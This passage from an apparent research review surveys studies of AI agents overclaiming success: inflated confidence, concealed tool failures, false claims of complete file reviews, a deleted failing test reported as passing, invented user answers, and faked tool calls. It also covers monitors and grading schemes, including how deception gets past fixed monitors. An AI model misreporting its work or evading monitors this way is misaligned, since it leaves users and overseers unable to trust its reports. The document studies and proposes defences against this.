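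In a separate experiment, the six models competed for tasks. Each submitted a price and a probability of success, and the operator gave the task to the model with the best expected value based on those bids. The market solved 29 of 50 tasks in one run and 23 in another. In the second run, Gemini bid aggressively and won more of the tasks, but it performed poorly and displaced models that were better suited. This is the closest case to a contractor winning a tender through optimism. When a single model assigned the tasks directly, without bids, 27 were solved. These totals can't show which method is better, because two runs of the same market differed by six tasks.

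### Correcting the bids

A buyer who knows that bidders exaggerate can correct for this before choosing. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that splits a question into steps and auctions each step to one of two models. Before comparing the models' stated confidence, the system corrects it separately for each kind of task, using their records on public test questions with known answers.

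Suppose one model reports 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time at that level, while the other reports 85% and is right 80% of the time. An uncorrected auction picks the first model and a corrected one picks the second. The correction works like bid shading, except that the buyer, not the bidder, makes the adjustment.

| Test | Best single model | Auction with stated confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
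|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about scientific papers (SPIQA) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Visual math (MathVision) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction beat the best single model on all five tests with the correction, but did worse than that model on four of them without it. Its lead was marginal in scientific programming, where the records used for the correction came from a different kind of programming. The math competition has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. Telling the system the right answers as it went along also raised its MMLU-Pro score, which was 70.7% without that help.

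Agora's models had no stated reason to exaggerate. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how incentives change the confidence agents report. They kept each agent's answer and evidence fixed and asked it to report its confidence again under announced rules. When the rules offered a payoff only for being selected, stated confidence rose by 21.8 percentage points compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Adding a payoff for accurate probabilities reduced the increase to 7.0 points.

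The evidence had not changed, so agents raised their claims in response to the incentive, which was part of the prompt. An agent might learn the same response from being selected in training, but this experiment involved no training.

### Harder tasks and newer models

The same models can look badly overconfident in one study and underconfident in another. Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on software repairs, along with two closely related versions of GPT-5.2.

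| Model | Easier repairs: stated / solved | Harder repairs: stated / solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% / 81% | 64% / 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% / 81% | 99% / 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% / 81% | 70% / 35% |

Success rates were 46 to 59 percentage points lower on the harder repairs. Claude's estimate was only about 12 points lower, and the other two models' estimates were higher. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions and gave the models different access to the code. But it suggests that much of the overconfidence comes from failing to adjust for difficulty, and that tests made up of hard tasks will tend to show more of it.

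In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found something similar in newer models that work through a computer's command line. They measured success more reliably than most studies do, by having each model attempt each task 32 times. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. The gaps were 2 to 3 points larger on the harder set.

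These gaps imply average estimates of about 86%, 77% and 80% on the easier set, where the models succeeded 73%, 55% and 42% of the time. The three models gave similar estimates and differed mainly in how often they succeeded. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Commercial agents overestimated themselves in financial forecasting too. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to predict investment returns and stated the chance that each would beat a simple benchmark on new data. When three commercial agents concluded that their model would beat the benchmark, they put the chance at 59%, 69% and 66% on average. Their models did so 41%, 48% and 35% of the time, respectively. Some of this gap may be the optimizer's curse,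 because the comparison includes only cases where the agent was optimistic.

An agent can report success at close to its real rate. In the robotics tests in *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 57 of 75 attempts and succeeded on 55. It falsely claimed success on 3 of its 20 failures, while Claude Opus 5 did so on 13 of 38 failures in one software setup and 11 of 41 in another. Astra used different software from Opus, which may explain part of the difference. Judging whether a robot has finished a task is also easier than predicting whether it will.

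### What the errors suggest about their cause

Overconfidence is common but not universal, and none of these studies isolates the effect of preference training. The models had been through several kinds of training, and no study compared the same model's forecasts before and after any one of them. Differences between the Claude, GPT and Gemini families could come from preference training, but also from their data, skills or other training.

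Training that only inflated the models' estimates would not change how well those estimates separated successes from failures, but on the harder repairs the separation was close to chance. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left little room to rank the tasks, so inflation may have contributed to its poor result. The other two models' estimates had plenty of room to vary but still ranked the tasks poorly, so those models probably lacked useful knowledge of what they could do.

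Self-promotion doesn't explain the results well either. In a small test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's repairs. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both models may have recognized that GPT's work was better. They were overconfident about each other's repairs as well as their own, which suggests that they overestimate plausible-looking code in general.

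*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers another explanation, that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to. This could explain why the Sonnet models grow more confident during a task, but not why estimates are high before any work has begun or why a reviewer that did none of the work also gives high estimates.

The models may also have learned overconfidence from people. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated, so a model trained to imitate human writing could be overconfident even before preference training. They also cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues that compared people with language models on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, and found that the models' confidence judgments were generally as accurate as people's or better.

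Models may also contain information about their chances of success that ordinary training never teaches them to report. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicted a coding agent's success from its internal activations with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the programming language. Predictions based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words reached only 0.56 to 0.63. The activation-based method learned from records of success and failure, so it may have found signs of difficulty that the agent does not use.

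Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating probabilities that matched its results. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. So a model may be overconfident partly because nothing in its training rewarded accurate forecasts, whether or not raters also preferred optimistic ones.

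Testing the effect of preference training would require versions of one model from just before and just after it. The comparison would also have to account for changes in skill. For example, Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, was 16 points less overconfident than the original on the easier command-line tasks, but its average estimate was only about 3 points lower. The rest of the improvement came from solving more tasks. Similarly, a model that solved fewer tasks after preference training could look more overconfident even if its estimates had not risen. Researchers would therefore need to compare the estimates on tasks that both versions solve equally often.

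## What agents do and report when a task cannot be, or is not, finished

Agents rarely state a probability of success unless asked. They usually start work, which implies that they expect to finish, and write a report afterward. How they behave when they can't finish is therefore a more practical test of overclaiming than their forecasts.

### Declining an infeasible task

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2026) tested whether agents decline infeasible tasks. Its method, FeasiGen, takes a task that agents can do and removes a tool the task needs. Three leading models first attempted 2,327 tasks from four public datasets, each with a fixed set of tools. Suppose one model buys a train ticket with a search tool and a payment tool, while the others use a timetable tool and the same payment tool. Only the payment tool appears in every successful attempt, so FeasiGen removes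 it.

This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% of those were infeasible. Nine models then received the tasks, with instructions to judge feasibility first and give a stop signal if a required tool was missing.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Infeasible tasks continued, average | Infeasible airline and retail tasks continued |
|---|---|---|---|
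| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

The models completed similar shares of the original tasks but differed widely in how often they continued with the infeasible ones. The averages give each dataset equal weight, although the airline and retail set has only 107 tasks. Across all 1,036 tasks, the range is about 22% to 65%.

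These rates count any response without a stop signal as continuing, even if it conveyed the problem in some other way, so they are not rates of overclaiming. The largest Qwen model, for instance, sometimes suggested outside services the user could try. Other responses were clearly unsupported. In 91 of the 100 cases that Cheng and colleagues checked by hand, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools.

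They suspect that models had memorized some answers from the public datasets, and they list how many infeasible tasks each model completed correctly. But those counts match the number of tasks each model continued. That would mean no continued attempt failed, so the counts are probably mislabeled.

Models often failed to stop even though they could recognize that a task was infeasible. Cheng and colleagues also split the job between a planner, which works out what the task requires, and an executor, which calls the tools. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of the infeasible tasks. With the same model as planner, the system continued with 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the executor. The model could evidently spot most missing tools, but did so reliably only when it had to list what the task needed before acting. But a planner that rejected every task would score 0%, so these figures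 need to be read alongside how often a planner rejects feasible tasks.

Larger models weren't always better at stopping. Llama 3.1 405B continued more often than the 70B version, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that its training rewarded it for staying engaged rather than refusing. That would fit the argument about preference training, but they compared finished models without varying how they were trained.

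By 2024, models could recognize cruder kinds of infeasibility. *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) tested models that could only read and write text. Some requests required physical action, such as dusting a bookshelf, and others required going online, handling images or sound, or being self-aware. The models rated their confidence that each request was feasible. GPT-4's ratings, made without attempting the requests, separated about 1,900 infeasible requests from 1,850 feasible ones with an AUROC of 0.965.

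Models tended to attempt infeasible tasks when nobody asked them about feasibility. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training only on feasible tasks, which gives a model no examples of saying "I can't do this." This explanation doesn't require an approval gap.

### When a tool fails

A task can also become infeasible after the agent has started. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something prevented the agent from doing what the user had asked. They call a report that makes a failed task look successful "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide problems from their superiors. Their definition depends on whether the report matches what happened and doesn't require intent, so it is close to how "overclaim" is used here.

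| What went wrong | Average share of runs that concealed it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent had no tool to download a file | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to be downloaded did not exist | 60.7% | 0.0–82.5% |

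In the third row, agents concealed the problem if they answered from the similar file without saying so. When the file they were meant to download did not exist, agents invented one and passed it off as real in 45% of runs on average. Guo and colleagues judged this leniently, counting an agent as honest if the invented file contained any hint that it was synthetic.

GPT-5 never concealed that a file did not exist, but it concealed the lack of a download tool in 72.5% of runs. OpenAI had trained it to admit failures, which may explain the first result. If so, the training did not carry over well to the very similar problem of a missing tool.

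Some of the concealment came from the users' instructions. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to admit failure. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problems also reduced concealment, but they still concealed between 25% and 50% of failures.

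### One added instruction

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) got a much larger improvement from a short instruction. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up exact values, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and set up the tool so that it never returned a usable one. They wanted to know whether agents tell the truth afterward, whereas earlier work on the AgentAbstain benchmark had measured whether agents refrain from acting.

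The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's result didn't support, or if it withheld the value but gave a false reason for doing so, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. With a system prompt like one a company might write, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. They then required the model to begin each response with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED, and listed what counted as a failure. The rate fell to 0.87%. Of the 688 questions in the main analysis, 92 got an honest answer only with the new instruction, and one got an honest answer only without it.

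| Instructions | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's result | 14.1% |
| The same, plus an instruction to check the result | 6.5% |
| Check the result, with no instruction to rely on it | 4.5% |
| Base the answer on the result, but first state OK or FAILED | 0.87% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needed a named alternative to answering. They also examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to three of these prompts reduced dishonest responses by between about half and nearly four fifths. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the questions set aside for the final test.

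"Dishonest" is a strong word for some of these responses. It includes reporting the balance as "[REDACTED]", which would hardly fool anyone. Redacted results had the highest rate of responses labeled dishonest, at 45.3%. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to check that the model still accepts good results before relying on the instruction.

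When the tool returned an explicit error, the dishonest rate was 0% even without the status line. The model answered dishonestly only when the tool reported success but supplied nothing usable. This seems to conflict with the upward-deception study, where many of the broken tools returned error messages and agents still concealed most failures. The two studies used different models, and the agents in the upward-deception study had longer tasks that often required a finished product. An error message may be enough to get an honest answer to a single question, but not enough to keep an agent from concealing the failure when it still has to write a report.

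### What this implies about training

If a short instruction can remove nearly all of a model's false reports, its training is very unlikely to have given it a fixed habit of claiming success. Training may still determine what the model does when its instructions don't mention failure. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated refusals well below false answers, so a model trained on such ratings might learn to answer by default. An instruction that explicitly permits failure could override that default. A reward-seeking model would also change its behavior, because the instruction indicates what a grader would want.

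Guo and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, suggesting that training puts more weight on sounding helpful and complete than on sticking to verifiable information. They also suggest that agents treat tool errors as minor glitches because nothing marks them as serious. They did not test either idea. A model trained mostly with working tools could behave the same way even if its raters had no preference for confident claims.

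Comparing a model before and after preference training could test this, as with forecasts. If the later version concealed more failures when its prompt didn't mention them, but the status line removed the difference, the training would have changed the model's default behavior without making it hard to override.

### Claiming to have read every file

In the experiments described so far, the researchers prevented the agents from succeeding, but Smyth and colleagues gave agents long but feasible jobs. The five scenarios in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, include planning work for a software team, checking a collection of mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. In each, the agent has to review a set of files and state how it scoped its review. All the files fit within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so a model could have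 read everything.

The study tested 12 models, with 20 runs per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning they either falsely claimed to be complete or did not mention the unread files.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
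|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

The test for whether an agent read a file is lenient, requiring only that it saw one line that appears in no other file, even through a search. Among runs that passed this test for every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines, so a stricter test would have found more incomplete reviews. The lenient test also makes false claims of reading a file in full harder to excuse, because the agents making them had seen none of the file's unique lines.

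False claims of a complete review could harm users. Agents that made them missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The comparison pools all five scenarios, so some of the difference may arise because false claims were more common where the defects were harder to find. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users would know to look further.

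The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed completeness, while Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. Grok-4.6 would look like the most honest of the 12 models if only explicit false claims were counted.

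Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to mislead when they had left a file unread. The three GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, even though OpenAI had by then begun rewarding models for honest admissions on infeasible tasks. The reviews were feasible, so that training may not have covered this kind of failure.

These percentages do not measure how often agents behave this way in their work generally. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios largely by trial and error with Claude Opus, and made them demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. Five scenarios is also a small sample of tasks, however many times each model repeats them.

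### Sessions with real users

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found a far lower rate in real use. Transluce analyzed about 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from its own staff. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had oversold its work, meaning that a reasonable user would think things had gone materially better than the record showed. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 internal ones.

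In one public session, a user asked an agent to update a set of software tests. The agent removed a failing test that it couldn't convert, then reported, with a green check mark, that the tests had been converted. In another session, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user 16 questions but returned an empty answer each time. The agent invented all 16 answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

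Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they count. OverclaimBench's 80.4% covers only incomplete reviews. Of all its runs, 54.6% were misleading and 35.9% contained an explicit false claim. The 1.8% covers all sessions but counts only severe overselling, which had to have serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or be flagrant, such as reading a failing test and reporting a pass.

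*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a milder case, in which an agent listed a new menu link as "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check at a glance. A false claim to have read every file could be milder or more serious, depending on whether the agent had some basis for believing it.

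The tasks also differed, since OverclaimBench consists of long reviews that tempt an agent to stop early, while ordinary sessions probably include many short jobs whose results the user sees at once. The session study was also more likely to miss cases. Smyth and colleagues could compare a report with a list of opened files, but the Transluce judge had to search whole transcripts, and the researchers found lies of omission especially hard to spot. A second model then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it, which removed false alarms but could not recover missed cases.

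The rates are therefore compatible. The 1.8% is best read as a minimum rate of overselling in the public sessions, and the OverclaimBench figures as the rate on tasks chosen because agents tend to leave them unfinished. The rate was much lower among Transluce's own staff, but the reason is unclear because the two groups used different models for different tasks.

### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described similar problems in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large research and programming projects, often leaving them to work alone for long periods. On large tasks with vague specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts, especially those that were difficult and hard to check, and then said it had finished. Its reports often included a long list of completed work, sometimes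 with check marks, and left out or played down what it had not done.

Greenblatt tried to prevent this by letting the agent stop only after it output a sentence confirming that it had completed the task and a checklist. The agent sometimes output this sentence when it was false. He also had other AI agents review the work. When they found gaps, the first agent would cite nonexistent time constraints, and the reviewers often accepted these excuses. His final setup mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated.

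He calls the behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks its main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. For example, an agent might learn that it gets more reward for silently skipping part of a task than for trying that part and visibly failing. His explanation is a guess from experience, but it is consistent with the view that automated graders contribute more to false completion claims than people's preferences do.

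Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. Both predictions are about tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He expects similar behavior to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. Later models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 still misled in most of the OverclaimBench reviews they did not complete, which suggests the problem had not disappeared by then, though those reviews differ from his projects.

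His account is useful for its detail, but he reports no overall rates for these omissions. He acknowledges that his way of using AI makes such problems more common. He also says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly in an obviously intentional way.

### System cards and METR's reports

Some *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, now cover overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

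Anthropic's figures suggest rapid progress on at least one test. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But Fable 5's low rate on Anthropic's test evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of report, since the model falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all runs on OverclaimBench.

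Anthropic has also published less flattering evidence. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the card's account of 886 sessions in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 internally. It identifies six recurring patterns of failure. Among other faults, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This finding concerns instructed falsehoods rather than spontaneous overclaims, but it shows that honesty doesn't improve steadily from one release to the next.

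Developers also change their tests, which makes trends harder to follow. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026 and added new results for GPT-6 Astra alongside the original ones.

In reports cited by Smyth and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that models overclaim, that some agents fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and that cheating was more common on its hardest tasks. METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of the agents expected a grader to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. OverclaimBench relies on comparing an agent's report with its record, which works only if the agent can't alter the record.

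### Noticing a failure and reporting it

An agent may give a false report because it did not notice that it had failed, or because it noticed and left the failure out. If training rewarded claims of success, one would expect agents to leave out failures they had noticed.

Some agents recorded a problem in their own text just before giving a report that omitted it. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that searched for the dose of the drug Xarelto, logged "Dose found: None," and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent that removed the failing test had noted the removal in its reasoning moments before it reported success.

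Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed all the instructions, it usually said at once that it hadn't. In one case, an installation script failed with error messages, but the agent announced that the new machines were ready. When he later asked about the problem, it acknowledged that the script had failed. This suggests that the agent could easily have given an accurate report, but it isn't evidence that the agent had recognized the failure when it wrote the false one, because the question may have prompted it to check its work for the first time.

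In other cases, a better explanation is that the agent did not notice its failure. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models were poor at recognizing a failure while still working on a task. Delegation creates a similar difficulty, because an agent that hands files to subagents (other agents it directs) may see only their summaries, and so may believe what it reports. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate, more reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of each model's reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

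Researchers could separate the two causes by copying an agent's session just before it writes its final report. They would let one copy write the report as usual and ask the other to list the unopened files. If the second copy listed them correctly in most of the runs where the first falsely claimed a complete review, failing to notice the unopened files could not explain most of the false claims. The researchers would also have to ask the same question of agents that had opened every file, since a model might name some files only because the question implies that some were unopened.

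## Rewards and contract rules that discourage overclaiming

Public buyers have several ways to protect themselves from bids that are too low. Most of these have a rough counterpart in AI training, but none works in exactly the same way there, often because an agent has no money to lose.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

A buyer that pays only on completion won't pay for unfinished work, but firms can still bid too low. In the earlier example, the city paid nothing until a firm finished the repair, and a firm that could abandon the job still bid 100 when its expected cost was 120. Many buyers therefore also require a *performance bond*, a guarantee from a bank or insurer that pays the buyer if the contractor defaults. The guarantor then tries to recover the money from the contractor.

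Suppose abandoning the job would cost the firm a bond of size B. The firm breaks even when 0.8 × bid = 80 + 0.2 × B, so it bids 100 + B/4. A bond of 80 raises the bid to 120, the full expected cost. At that price the firm no longer gains by abandoning the job when the foundations are bad, because finishing would mean spending another 200 to collect 120, a loss of 80, and leaving would also cost it 80. A contractor without assets can't repay the guarantor, so guarantors have good reason to check a firm's finances before issuing a bond.

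The closest training method waits until the rater knows the outcome before asking for feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants much like the ones that learned to give false assurances about product features. A simulated customer asked about products whose features only the assistant could see, then bought one or left. A larger language model playing the customer then compared two such conversations. In ordinary training it compared them immediately, while in hindsight training it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchased television had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

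They measured the customer's true benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1. They also had 200 people shop with assistants trained in each way.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
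| Simulated customers: true benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants. Immediate ratings would therefore have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the assistant that served customers much better. The simulated customers, however, were far more satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate feedback, so simulations may exaggerate how much people reward false assurances. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and training algorithms.

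The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate, because the assistant's reply cannot influence them and the assistant gains nothing by raising the customer's expectations. When Liang and colleagues used the assistant's own, smaller model to simulate outcomes, the true benefit was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far better than with immediate feedback. But simulating a purchase mostly means checking a product against a requirement. To simulate a customer's experience of a billing migration, the model would have to work out that the database code will fail, which may be as hard as doing the migration.

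Even in hindsight, people learn little about the opportunities they missed. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information. So an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would get no complaint, much like the booking assistant that learned to discourage travel.

A bond covers the job the customer is paying for, whereas training feedback covers only practice tasks. A released agent therefore faces no penalty for a false promise. But an agent can't go bankrupt during training, so the developer can make the penalty for a false claim as large as it likes.

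### Checking claims against the record

European Union procurement law requires public buyers to ask a contractor to explain a bid that appears abnormally low. The contractor may reply that it owns a quarry next to the site, or it may discover that it misread the drawings. The explanation helps the buyer tell efficient firms from careless ones, whereas Italy's average-bid tenders put both at the same disadvantage.

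In training, a grader can compare an agent's report with the record of its actions. Smyth and colleagues recommend this because a convincing report doesn't prove that the agent did the work. They say this differs from scoring each step separately, because a grader can read the whole record and still give a single score.

A grader that never changes may stop working as the agent learns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained the grader along with the agent. Their *monitor* reads the full record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception, quoting evidence, or reports that it found none. A separate *verifier* checks that the quotations appear in the record and that they support the accusation. The monitor gains from supported accusations and loses from unsupported ones. The agent's payoff is

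task reward − λ × verified deception score.

If the task reward lies between 0 and 1 and λ is above 1, the penalty for a fully confirmed accusation is larger than any reward the agent could get from the task. The penalty helps only if the monitor catches enough false claims, as in the earlier calculation of when claiming benefits the agent.

In one test, agents answered questions using a search tool, but could also reach a forbidden source that contained the answers. The agents had already learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to use the forbidden source almost every time. The table shows the results of further training a 4-billion-parameter model.

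| Training | Correct without the forbidden source | Used the forbidden source | Used it and presented the answer as an ordinary search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 99.9% | 7.4% |
| Fixed monitor giving a verdict | 0.1% | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| Fixed monitor giving a critique | 0.0% | 97.3% | 48.5% |
| Monitor trained with the agent | 46.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column shows the behavior closest to overclaiming, in which agents misreported how they had found the answer. Both fixed monitors made this misreporting more common in the 4-billion-parameter model. The monitors worked better with an 8-billion-parameter model, but agents still used the forbidden source in 25–37% of cases. Li and colleagues explain that once a deceptive response gets past a fixed monitor, training reinforces it until it dominates the agent's behavior.

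They also found that a strict fixed monitor can prevent an agent from learning the task. In an extreme case, a small Google model trained to monitor its own reasoning stopped using the forbidden source but answered no questions correctly.

The verifier needs to be reliable too. When the researchers removed the check for exact quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden source 99.9% of the time. The monitor can be much weaker than the agent. A 3-billion-parameter monitor supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a monitor of the agent's size. This is encouraging for developers whose agents are more capable than their graders, although the forbidden source was easy to spot in the record.

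A grader can check the record only after the work is done, so comparing an agent's report with the record can discourage false completion claims but reveals little about an unrealistic promise. Cheng and colleagues used a planner that had to list the tools a task required before anyone acted. This is closer to tender screening, in which a buyer questions a low bid before the work starts.

### Correcting for past performance

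Buyers can also consider a contractor's past performance, for example by giving points for earlier contracts finished on time and within budget. *Reference-class forecasting* applies the same idea to a type of project. The forecaster adjusts an estimate based on the plans to reflect how similar projects turned out. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated on average, so a forecaster would raise a rail estimate from 100 to 145.

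This makes the budget more realistic, but it doesn't help the buyer choose between two rail projects, because both estimates rise by the same percentage. For much the same reason, summaries of past results did little to raise the profits of Fradkin and Krishnan's models. The Agora system's separate corrections for each kind of task were more useful because they could change which model won.

A track record can mislead if it covers only selected cases. The 45% overrun comes from railways that governments chose to build, partly because their estimates looked good. If the optimizer's curse caused some of that overrun, adding 45% would overcorrect the estimate for a randomly chosen proposal. If a company gives an agent only the tasks for which it stated the highest confidence, the agent's record will make it look more overconfident than it is in general. Agora avoided this problem by using test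 questions that every model had answered.

New versions of a model, like new firms, also lack a record of their own. A contractor with a poor record has an incentive to improve its work to win future contracts, but an agent has that incentive only if its training uses the record.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* scores a stated probability against the actual outcome so that the best strategy is to state one's real estimate. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, so the agent's training reward is the negative of the score.

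Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing the billing migration.

| Stated chance | Reward if it succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.33 |

More generally, if the real chance is p, the average reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

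The agent can change only the last term, which is zero when q = p. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were just the distance between q and a, the average penalty in this example would be 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q. The agent would minimize that penalty by claiming to be certain (q = 1).

But the Brier score alone creates a different problem. An agent that deliberately fails and states a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

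reward = a − (q − a)².

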